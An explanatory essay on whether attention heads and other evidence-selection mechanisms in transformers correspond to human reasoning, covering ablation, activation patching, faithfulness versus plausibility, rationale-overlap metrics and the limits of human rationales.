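# Do the Mechanisms That Select Evidence in Neural Networks Correspond to Human Reasoning?

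## How neural networks select evidence, and what a match with human reasoning could mean

A neural network selects evidence when it gives some parts of its input more influence on the answer than others. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned from examples, not on rules written by a programmer. Most current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information from one place in a text to another. When a transformer answers a question about a document, some heads put most of their weight on a sentence or two, often the ones a person would underline.

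Because of that resemblance, researchers have compared models' selections with the passages people mark as reasons, the words they look at, the way they retrieve a word from memory while reading, and the mistakes they make. A match in any of these could mean a good deal or very little. Two systems can pick the same sentence because they work alike, or because the sentence contains the answer and any system that answers correctly has to find it.

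### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. It then uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism that moves information between tokens. The rest of each layer processes each position separately.

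An attention head computes three further vectors from the current vector of each token. The query acts like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every token within reach, which in a text-generating model means the token itself and all earlier ones. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The head then turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to blend the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

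Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d, which would hamper training. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, then e², e¹ and e⁰ are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.67 therefore shows that a token matched the query better than the other tokens did, but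 not necessarily that it matched well. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head still gives weight to tokens when nothing in the text is relevant.

A model runs many heads in parallel. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many studies still use because it is easy to analyze, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head's output is multiplied by another matrix, the output projection, and added to a running total at that position, which later layers use as input. In this literature, a head "attends" to a token when it gives the token a large weight. Whether this has anything to do with human attention is an open question.

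### Why a weight is not yet an influence

The blend depends on both the values and the weights. If the first of the same three tokens has a value of length 0.1 and the other two have values of length 1, the head adds vectors of length 0.067, 0.24 and 0.09, so the token with two thirds of the attention contributes least. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted value instead of the weight alone.

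Trained models routinely produce this situation. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the marker that opens every text and carries no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value at the sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value in the same head. Barbero and colleagues interpret the sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing by default. For instance, one head in Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, which has the shortest value.

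Direction matters too, since values that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine the three factors in one quantity. If α is the attention weight, v the value after the output projection and o the output, a token's contribution is

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(v, o)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and the cosine runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). The contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but some can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B the attention weight by itself accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contribution across all tokens. Leaving out the first token raised this to about 45%, and adding direction raised it to 83%. Even the sink turned out not to be idle. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank its value towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse, apparently because the sink's value points against those of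 ordinary tokens and cancels the drift that many tiny weights would add up to.

The relation between attention weight and contribution differs across models, so no single correction factor can convert one into the other. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that take both images and text. In several model families, the sinks received 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3 to 16% of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4, tokens with the same attention pattern supplied most of the output.

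These calculations all happen inside one layer, and a head's output may not affect the answer if later layers don't use it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, found two heads in the first layer with equally concentrated attention, only one of which had a large effect when removed. Two heads may also carry the same fact, so that removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. Kadem and Zheng describe an early study of BERT, a Google model from 2018, in which most of the 144 heads made little difference when researchers removed them one at a time.

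### Ablation and activation patching

Finding out what a head contributes to the answer therefore takes an experiment. The simplest is ablation, in which researchers run the model twice on the same input, first normally and then with the head's output set to zero and the rest of the model running as usual. They record how strongly the model favours the right answer each time, and the drop between the two runs measures how much the model depended on the head. Because an output of exactly zero may never occur in normal operation, some researchers instead substitute the head's average output over many texts, which they call mean ablation.

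Head ablation is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows this with GPT-2 small on a copying task, in which the model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. An existing piece of code meant to remove a single head instead zeroed a slice of the output after the projection had mixed all the heads together. Its results had almost no correlation with those of the corrected method (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The choice of measure also matters. The model scored 0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy there, whatever the removed head did.

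With these faults repaired, ablating one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Ablating a randomly chosen head lowered the log-probability by 0.03. This is solid evidence that the top heads matter for copying, but much weaker evidence that copying is their specific function, because the damage was not reliably greater on the copying task than on arithmetic, and a larger rerun weakened the case further. Huang declines to say that the heads compute the copying, which seems right, and anyone comparing such heads with human memory should be at least as careful.

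Activation patching gets closer to what a head carries. It needs a pair of inputs that differ in one detail, say "Ana lives in Rome" and "Ana lives in Bern", each followed by the question of where Ana lives. In the form that *HydraHead* (2026) describes, the steps are these:

1. Run the model on the Rome text and record the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Bern".
2. Run it on the Bern text and save the output of the head under study.
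3. Run the Rome text again, with the saved output in place of the head's own.
4. See how far the difference has moved towards "Bern".

A large shift means that the head's output carries something that separates the two texts and that the answer depends on it.

Ablating a head and patching it can give different results. Ablation may hurt performance only because it disrupts later layers, and a patch may change the answer even though other heads would have compensated for an ablation. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore looked for heads that pass both tests. They gave the small open model Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols, varied how many there were of each, and searched for the heads that transmit the effect of the count. They then gave it sixteen reports in ordinary language, some supporting one state of affairs and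 some the opposite one, and the task was to determine whether one state had more support. Counting words would not solve this task, because "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support the same state. Ablating eight heads chosen using only the symbol strings cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. So the heads affect how the model weighs evidence in sentences, but they are hardly a general-purpose counter, since sets that Li and colleagues chose for one ordering of the symbols sometimes failed badly on another.

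A small effect from ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because the rest of the network can appear to compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer was removed, another layer's effect increased, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation of this kind for many heads in later layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on to repair the damage. They reduced an important signal in steps instead of deleting it. If a backup switched on, the response should bend suddenly at some point, but they mostly saw straight lines. On this account, some components oppose the signal even in the intact model, and removing the signal only takes away what they were opposing. Under either account, a head whose ablation changes little may still have contributed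 a good deal.

A successful patch is not conclusive either. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that results depend on the replacement value, the measure and the choice of comparison inputs. It also cites a case in which a patch changed a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Four questions about one head

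The claim that a model "uses evidence as people do" can be split into four questions. The first is location agreement, or whether the component that selects evidence attends where people look or to what they mark. The second is whether the model relies on that evidence for its answer; an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relied on. The third is plausibility, or whether people would accept the selection as a reason for the answer. The fourth is process correspondence, or whether people carry out the same kind of operation.

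An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A passage reads: "Marta moved from Lisbon to Oslo in March. In June she opened a bakery there." The model is asked which city Marta's bakery is in, and it correctly answers "Oslo". Suppose that human readers look longest at "Oslo", "bakery" and "there", and mark "to Oslo" and "there" when asked for their reason. Four heads in the model behave as follows.

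| Head | What it does | Location agreement | Does the model rely on it? | Plausibility | Process correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attends to "bakery"; ablation changes nothing | Yes, with gaze | No | No: the word favours neither city | No |
| B | Attends to "Oslo"; ablation changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Attends to "Oslo" and copies it; ablation destroys the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it copies whichever city comes last |
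| D | Attends to the full stop after "March", where earlier layers have stored the gist of the sentence; ablation destroys the answer | No | Yes | No | Possibly |

Head C passes every test that uses only this passage, but it fails when the first sentence becomes "Marta moved to Oslo from Lisbon". The head then delivers "Lisbon", while a reader, who understands what "to" and "there" mean, still says Oslo. Head D, by contrast, may work rather like a reader, even though a full stop looks absurd as a reason, because it goes back to a stored gist of the sentence and reads off where Marta ended up.

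*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge might see a model's forecast of reoffending alongside a sensible-looking explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. To show that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful, they imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though none of the highlights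 would reflect how the model made its predictions.

This has a direct bearing on comparisons with human rationales, the words or passages that people mark as the reason for a judgement. Overlap with human rationales measures plausibility, and no amount of it shows that the model relied on those words. (Whether attention weights can serve as explanations at all has been in dispute since 2019.)

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers intervene on the input or the model and check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if an explanation ranks certain words as important, erasing them should change the answer, and erasing the rest should not. More generally, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions, within some tolerance, and if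 training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. The second condition rules out many convenient tests, including some that delete words or zero out heads. Madsen and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of assuming that a model uses a fact because a classifier can be trained to read it off the model's internal vectors. The classifier shows only that the fact is present there.

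Faithfulness is then a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same method. Anyone who reports that an explanation "is faithful" should therefore name the test used.

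### The level at which processes can match

To judge process correspondence, we need a criterion for when two very different machines do the same thing. Cognitive scientists usually take it from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with bird flight. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, which for a bird is staying aloft under the laws of aerodynamics. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as a pattern of flapping or soaring. The implementation level describes the physical parts, in this case the muscles, bones and feathers.

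In the Marta's bakery example, the problem is to find the city that the passage implies. The procedure might be to work out what "there" refers to, or to copy the last city named. The physical realisation is neurons in a human and matrix multiplication on chips in a model. Head C and a human reader solve the same problem, at least for the original wording, but they use different procedures. Nobody expects their physical realisations to match. Process correspondence belongs at the middle level, the procedure, where the same description could be true of both a brain and a transformer.

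It is easier for a model to solve the same problem as people than to solve it in the same way. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can match people at the computational level and still use different representations, algorithms or search strategies. Ku and colleagues describe a clear case in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. Someone counting one letter at a time would be about as accurate with 29 as with 30.

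A finding about attention heads is harder to place. Ku and colleagues list activation patching and induction heads (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it) under implementation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) places the study of a trained network's algorithms at the middle level, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word "mechanism" in language research to a similar reading of Marr. The disagreement is mostly about which description is meant. "This head in layer 5 writes this vector" describes one network's parts and could not be true of a person, but psychologists can ask whether people follow the procedure "find the last time this item occurred and retrieve what came next." Ku and colleagues concede that the two levels are not clearly separate in neural networks, so moving from one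 kind of statement to the other needs an argument each time.

Comparing a model with people also requires a linking hypothesis, which is a stated rule that maps a quantity in the model to a quantity in human behaviour. A familiar one is that people take longer to read words to which the model assigns lower probability. The choice matters because, as Shah and colleagues stress, a close fit under one linking hypothesis can weaken or vanish under another. For head D, one might propose that readers take longer to answer when the head spreads its weight more evenly over several stored sentences. Passages in which two people move house in the same month would be a fair test. If the head's weight spreads out on these passages and readers are no slower, either the linking hypothesis is wrong or the head and the readers are not doing the same thing.

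## Selected words compared with the passages people mark as reasons

To measure plausibility, researchers usually ask people to highlight the words that justify a label, then count how many of those words the model also selects. A common task is natural language inference, in which the reader decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis is "There are ten children playing", the right label is contradiction. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an annotation of this example in which the person marked only "Five" and "ten".

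The pair comes from e-SNLI, a collection of more than half a million sentence pairs that Camburu and colleagues published in 2018. Annotators saw the correct label and explained it by highlighting words in the two sentences and writing a short justification. Their instructions were to "focus on the non-obvious elements that induce the given relation" and to skip whatever the hypothesis repeats word for word (quoted in Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*). That is probably why "children" went unmarked, even though five and ten contradict each other only if they count the same things. Annotators highlighted about 18% of the words, mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

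In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues combined e-SNLI with six other datasets in a benchmark called ERASER, which also covers film reviews, claims to check against evidence, and questions about longer passages. ERASER gave the field a common format and set of scores, and many later studies use some version of them.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose a person marks 4 words, a model selects 5, and 3 coincide. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of the person's words that the model also selected, 3/4 or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), which is 0.67. Intersection over union divides the number of shared words by the number of words that either the person marked or the model selected, 3/6 or 0.50.

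None of these numbers takes account of how long the text is. In a text of six words, selections of 4 and 5 words have to share at least 3, so an F1 of 0.67 is the worst possible result. In a text of 20 words, five words picked at random would share only one with the person's four on average, for an F1 of 0.22, and 0.67 looks rather good. Some researchers therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

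κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 20-word text, the person and the model agree on 17 words, the 3 that both selected and the 14 that neither did, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, so kappa is 0.57. In the six-word text, the same selections give a kappa of −0.29, meaning the person and the model agree less than expected by chance.

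Attention gives every word some weight, whereas people either mark a word or leave it, which complicates the comparison. Researchers can select the words above a cut-off weight, or take as many top-weighted words as the person marked. They can also try every cut-off and report the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. This avoids an arbitrary choice but is less informative about any particular highlight a user would see.

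### Removing the words instead

ERASER also includes two scores that test faithfulness. Let x be the full text, r the selected words, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to its own answer y:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.30 without the selected words and 0.85 on those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness but low sufficiency, because a small drop means that the words were enough. Neither formula uses human judgement, and researchers can apply both to words that an attention head selected or that a person marked.

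As with other tests that delete words, the answer may change partly because the altered text is unfamiliar to the model. The test is also weak when the model is bad at the task. Fayyaz and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right on 31% of e-SNLI pairs before further training, about what guessing among three labels would give. Masking every word of the input changed none of its answers, so even an accurate explanation of them would have counted as unfaithful by this test.

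### The dispute over attention as explanation

Until 2019, papers on language models often printed attention weights as a heatmap over the text and let readers treat the darkest words as the model's reasons. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on models of the time. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and updates a running state at each word. A single attention layer then combined these states into one vector, which the model used to predict its answer.

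Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure is the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly. Another is the change in output when the word is left out. They compared how these measures rank words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. The gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the attention rankings.

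Attention weights that explain a prediction should also affect it. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed, shuffled the weights among the words and often saw almost no change in the prediction. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction practically unchanged, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" produced the same verdict. It is hard to believe that both sets of weights show why the model reached it. There were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where moving the attention did change positive predictions, presumably because they depend on a few words.

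Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped in weights that no trained network had produced. Alternative weights are bound to exist for any one text, because an average film review has about 179 words and only a single output number has to stay constant. A fair comparison would need a complete network that learned to make the same predictions with different attention on all texts, so they trained one. On film reviews, it had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network, and its attention differed from the original's almost as much as the measure allows.

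The rivals existed, but their weights were usually less useful than the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation and could not change the weights. On the film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the rival's. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter that the rival's had missed. However, on one of the four datasets, which was about types of anaemia, the rival's weights did just as well.

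Two controls showed that such experiments are easy to misread. On two news datasets, a network with equal weights on all words did about as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so changing the weights there could hardly have mattered. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network from eight random starting points, its attention on texts without diabetes varied a good deal even though no one had deliberately changed it.

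The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In these recurrent models, attention weights were informative about which words tend to matter, but they did not determine the prediction and could not serve as its only correct explanation. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent states weakened the agreement between attention and gradients, since the state at "waste" also carries information from the rest of the review. With an encoder that handled each word separately, that agreement rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that Jain and Wallace's requirement of a single explanation makes sense for faithfulness but not for plausibility. They noted that testing plausibility requires asking people, which neither paper did.

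Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so a weight in a late layer is even weaker evidence about the original word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a recent example, in which a language model was told not to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the word was strongest, attention at the moment of decision barely differed between the cases where the model used the word and those where it avoided it. The mention of the word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

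### Attention on e-SNLI, with and without training on rationales

In a study presented at a 2021 conference and put online in 2025, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot trained a recurrent network on e-SNLI and examined its attention on pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis. The attention was scattered, with much of it on determiners and punctuation, while the human annotators had marked nouns and verbs. A crude rule that scores each word by its similarity in meaning to the words of the other sentence matched the annotators' highlights better than the network's attention did.

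Their published figures measure this indirectly, by how well the human marks and the network's attention each identify the words that the rule scores above a cut-off. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect identification 1. At a cut-off of 0.7, the human marks scored 0.65 and the attention 0.56. Neither score is high, and the gap between them is reasonable but indirect evidence of low plausibility.

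Attention can have low plausibility because it faithfully reflects how the network chooses a label. Some labels in this collection can be predicted from the vocabulary of the hypothesis alone, because words about animals and the outdoors are more common in one class than in the others. A network that exploited this would attend to words that no annotator would give as a reason.

Attention can also be trained to match the human marks. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalised attention for departing from them. Plausibility rose on e-SNLI, on a set of hateful and harmless social media posts, and on restaurant reviews. Classification got worse on e-SNLI but not on the other two. They attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, which seems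 reasonable, because a model trained to match the resulting marks has to ignore every repeated word and so loses information it needs.

They also tried penalising diffuse attention without using any human marks. This helped up to a point, but when the penalty was too strong, the attention collapsed and the model's F1 fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. For a premise about two children lying on a rug, the attention ended up on "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. Stacking more recurrent layers improved performance but made attention less plausible under every method they tried. In preliminary experiments with transformers like BERT, they saw little hope of finding a single layer or head with plausible attention.

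That study did not measure faithfulness, but Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, which used a similar penalty. Their network classified how one party in a sentence affects or regards another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", attention focused on "Medicare" without the penalty and on "hurt" with it. To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn, found the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence the most, and checked its rank in the attention weights.

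On a corpus about who helps or harms whom, that word ranked between eighth and ninth on average before the attention was trained on human rationales and about second afterwards, so making the attention more plausible also made it more faithful. A hundred rationales were enough for nearly all of the improvement. Accuracy also rose from 80.4% to 88.7%.

Training did not have this effect on the other corpus, which covers opinions in general. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7%, and crowd workers preferred the trained attention to the untrained nearly twice as often as the reverse. But the most influential word ranked only about seventeenth by attention. The words above it held 69% of the attention, more than the 50% expected from random weights. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations are the cause. Rationales in the first corpus averaged fewer than two words, so training pushed attention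 onto the word that determines the answer. Those in the second averaged more than four and included words the network did not need, like "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

Rationale training may therefore make a model reason more like annotators say they do, or it may only change which words the model highlights. The overlap score improves in both cases, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

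### Large language models

With current models, researchers can find important words not only by reading off attention but also by multiplying each word's gradient by its input vector or asking the model which words were decisive. Fayyaz and colleagues compared the words these methods selected with human rationales on e-SNLI and on MedicalBios, which contains short biographies from which the model has to guess a medical occupation. They also masked the selected words and recorded how often the model's answer changed. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B after training on each task. Every method had to select as many words as the human annotator had marked.

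| How the words are selected | e-SNLI: overlap with human marks (F1, %) | e-SNLI: answers changed by masking (%) | MedicalBios: overlap (F1, %) | MedicalBios: answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 30.0 | 22.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Attention weights | 28.6 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 10.7 |
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| At random | 26.5 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Human marks | – | 51.0 | – | 22.3 |

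On e-SNLI, the words selected by attention did little better than chance on either plausibility (overlap with the human marks) or faithfulness (effect on the model's answers), while those selected by gradients did much better on both. On MedicalBios, the words the model named when asked had the highest overlap with the human marks, but the gradient words changed slightly more answers.

Masking the words people marked changed the most answers (bottom row), which shows that annotators marked words that matter to the task. It doesn't prove that the model uses human reasons. Removing "five" and "ten" from the example above removes the contradiction, so any competent reader would then answer differently.

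Asking the model scored below random selection on e-SNLI, but this may partly be because models sometimes named too few words or words that weren't in the text, and masking fewer words changes fewer answers.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, since revised with newer models, reached a more favourable conclusion about asking models to explain their answers. They had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters classify a text and then extract the words that supported the answer, and they compared only correct answers. On short English film reviews, kappa between model and human was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which articles tend to convey indirectly, and from 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, where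 words like "hours" and "day" are clear signs. On claims about the climate, each with five passages from Wikipedia, it was 0.12 to 0.24. Agreement was highest where the text contained obvious keywords, but those are the cases where a match is the weakest evidence of how models or people reason.

Brandl and Eberle masked words in the reviews and the news articles. Masking the words the models selected lowered their confidence in the answer at least as fast as masking the words people selected, and faster than masking words chosen from gradients and similar calculations. This seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues, but the comparison slightly favored the human and model selections. Brandl and Eberle masked those words in order of their measured effect, whereas they masked the other words in order of their calculated scores. Masking the models' selections in random order had a much weaker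 effect. I take the study as good evidence that the words models select include some influential ones, but as weak evidence that asking a model identifies influential words better than calculation does.

The calculated scores were often highest for the opening marker, an attention sink that the network does use. No annotator would call it a reason, so a method can lose plausibility because it correctly shows how a transformer works.

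Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a different standard, testing whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next. GPT-5 mini had to guess how another model would answer a second question about the same passage. For Llama-3-8B, showing GPT-5 mini the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised the share of exactly correct guesses by 16.9 percentage points, while showing it the most influential word or two lowered the share by 0.3 points. Most overlap studies score single words, which are easy to count but, on this evidence, do little to help a reader predict the model's answers.

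Step-by-step reasoning helped most, with a gain of 24.0 points. However, Llama-3's reasoning also improved guesses about other models by 18.2 points on average. Much of the information in that reasoning was therefore about the passage rather than Llama-3.

### How good is the human yardstick?

All overlap scores treat the human marks as correct. There are several reasons to doubt this, the first being that people disagree about what to mark. The three annotators whom Brandl and Eberle instructed personally for the climate claims reached an average kappa of only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given, and reasonable readers will differ on which passages are relevant to it. A model that scores 0.24 against such marks is closer to human performance than it first appears, though the comparison is rough because the model is scored against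 the annotators' combined marks.

Combining marks also hides disagreement. For one set of film reviews, Brandl and Eberle kept only the words that at least half of about eight annotators had chosen, which excludes any word that only a sizeable minority found decisive. Annotators also do not always explain their own judgement. For these reviews they chose a label and then marked their reasons, but for a second set, as in e-SNLI, they received the correct label and had to justify it. Those marks show how someone would defend a given answer, which may differ from how they would have reached it.

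The passages people mark can also contain too little to support the judgement. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to human marks from several datasets and found that the marks often scored poorly. In the pair about the children, for example, nobody could tell from "five" and "ten" alone that there is a contradiction. This is consistent with the finding that masking human marks changes many answers, since words can be necessary for a judgement without being enough for it. Low scores sometimes come from the formulas, because models differ in how they respond to very short inputs, and Carton and colleagues proposed corrections for that. But a selection procedure that reproduced the human marks exactly would still leave out part of what a reader needs.

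The most serious doubt is whether people know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and when asked about it, virtually all denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often rely on their ideas of what would be a sensible reason, as an outside observer would, rather than on any record of what happened in their minds.

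Choice-blindness experiments show the same thing more strikingly. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Those who missed a swap explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

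If people partly construct their rationales after deciding, a model that selects exactly the words they mark may still not reason as they did. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly compare plausible but unfaithful explanations to the way people rationalise what they have already done.

It is less clear how far this applies to highlighting. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report the cause of a judgement correctly when it is both prominent and plausible. The word "hurt" in the sentence about Medicare meets both conditions, so a person who marks it is probably right. Influences such as word order, or which passage a person happened to read first, do not. Researchers could run an ablation on people by hiding the marked words from new readers and checking whether their judgement changes. This would test whether the words matter to readers in general, but not whether they influenced the original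 annotator. Eye movements are another measure of what people select, and they don't depend on people's own accounts.

Defenders of rationales can reply that these objections don't matter if the aim is to find out what reasons people accept. Someone who contests a moderator's decision is entitled to a reason they can recognise as one, and we can fairly ask whether a system provides it, regardless of how the system or the annotators reached their decisions. This seems right, but word overlap measures only indirectly whether people would accept a reason. People may accept reasons they would not have marked themselves, and in earlier work that Brandl and Eberle cite, people did not always prefer explanations written by humans to those written by language models.

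Asking people directly is better, if one allows for their tendency to approve. Zhong and colleagues showed crowd workers attention maps for the corpus of opinions and asked whether the maps made sense as explanations. Workers approved 87.9% of the maps from untrained attention and 93.3% of those from trained attention, even though the trained weights were worse than chance at identifying the word that had most influenced the network.

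## Tests in which the evidence the model used is known

Researchers can build an input in which only one part can supply the answer, then check whether an attention head attends to that part or an explanation highlights it. This avoids the problems with two other tests. Overlap with human rationales doesn't show whether the model used the words, and deleting the words to find out gives the model unfamiliar text.

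False statements are a good way to test which evidence a model used. A language model will normally answer "Newport" from memory when asked where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters. If it answers "Ankara" after reading a passage that puts the headquarters in Turkey, it must have used the passage. Nobody has to judge whether the passage is a good reason for that answer. This makes the test strong evidence about the model, but it also means that a component of the model can pass without resembling anything people do when they read.

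### Ankara, Calgary and Santiago

The football club comes from a benchmark that Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They first asked each model the question without any passage, and kept only items where the passage contradicted the model's own answer. They then used four kinds of prompt:

- Conflicting: one passage places the club's headquarters in Ankara.
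- Irrelevant: one passage says that a wrestling company has its headquarters in Santiago, Chile, and doesn't mention the club.
- Double conflicting: one passage about the club names Ankara and another names Calgary.
- Mixed: the wrestling passage comes first, followed by the Ankara passage.

They also reversed the order of the passages in the last two. The questions came from four datasets. In two of these, the passages were one or two sentences long, and in the others they were at least ten times as long. The five open models were small by current standards, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

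This test differs most clearly from measuring overlap with human marks in the case of the irrelevant passage. If a model answers "Santiago", a correct explanation has to highlight "Santiago", even though no reader would accept a wrestling company's address as a reason for the answer.

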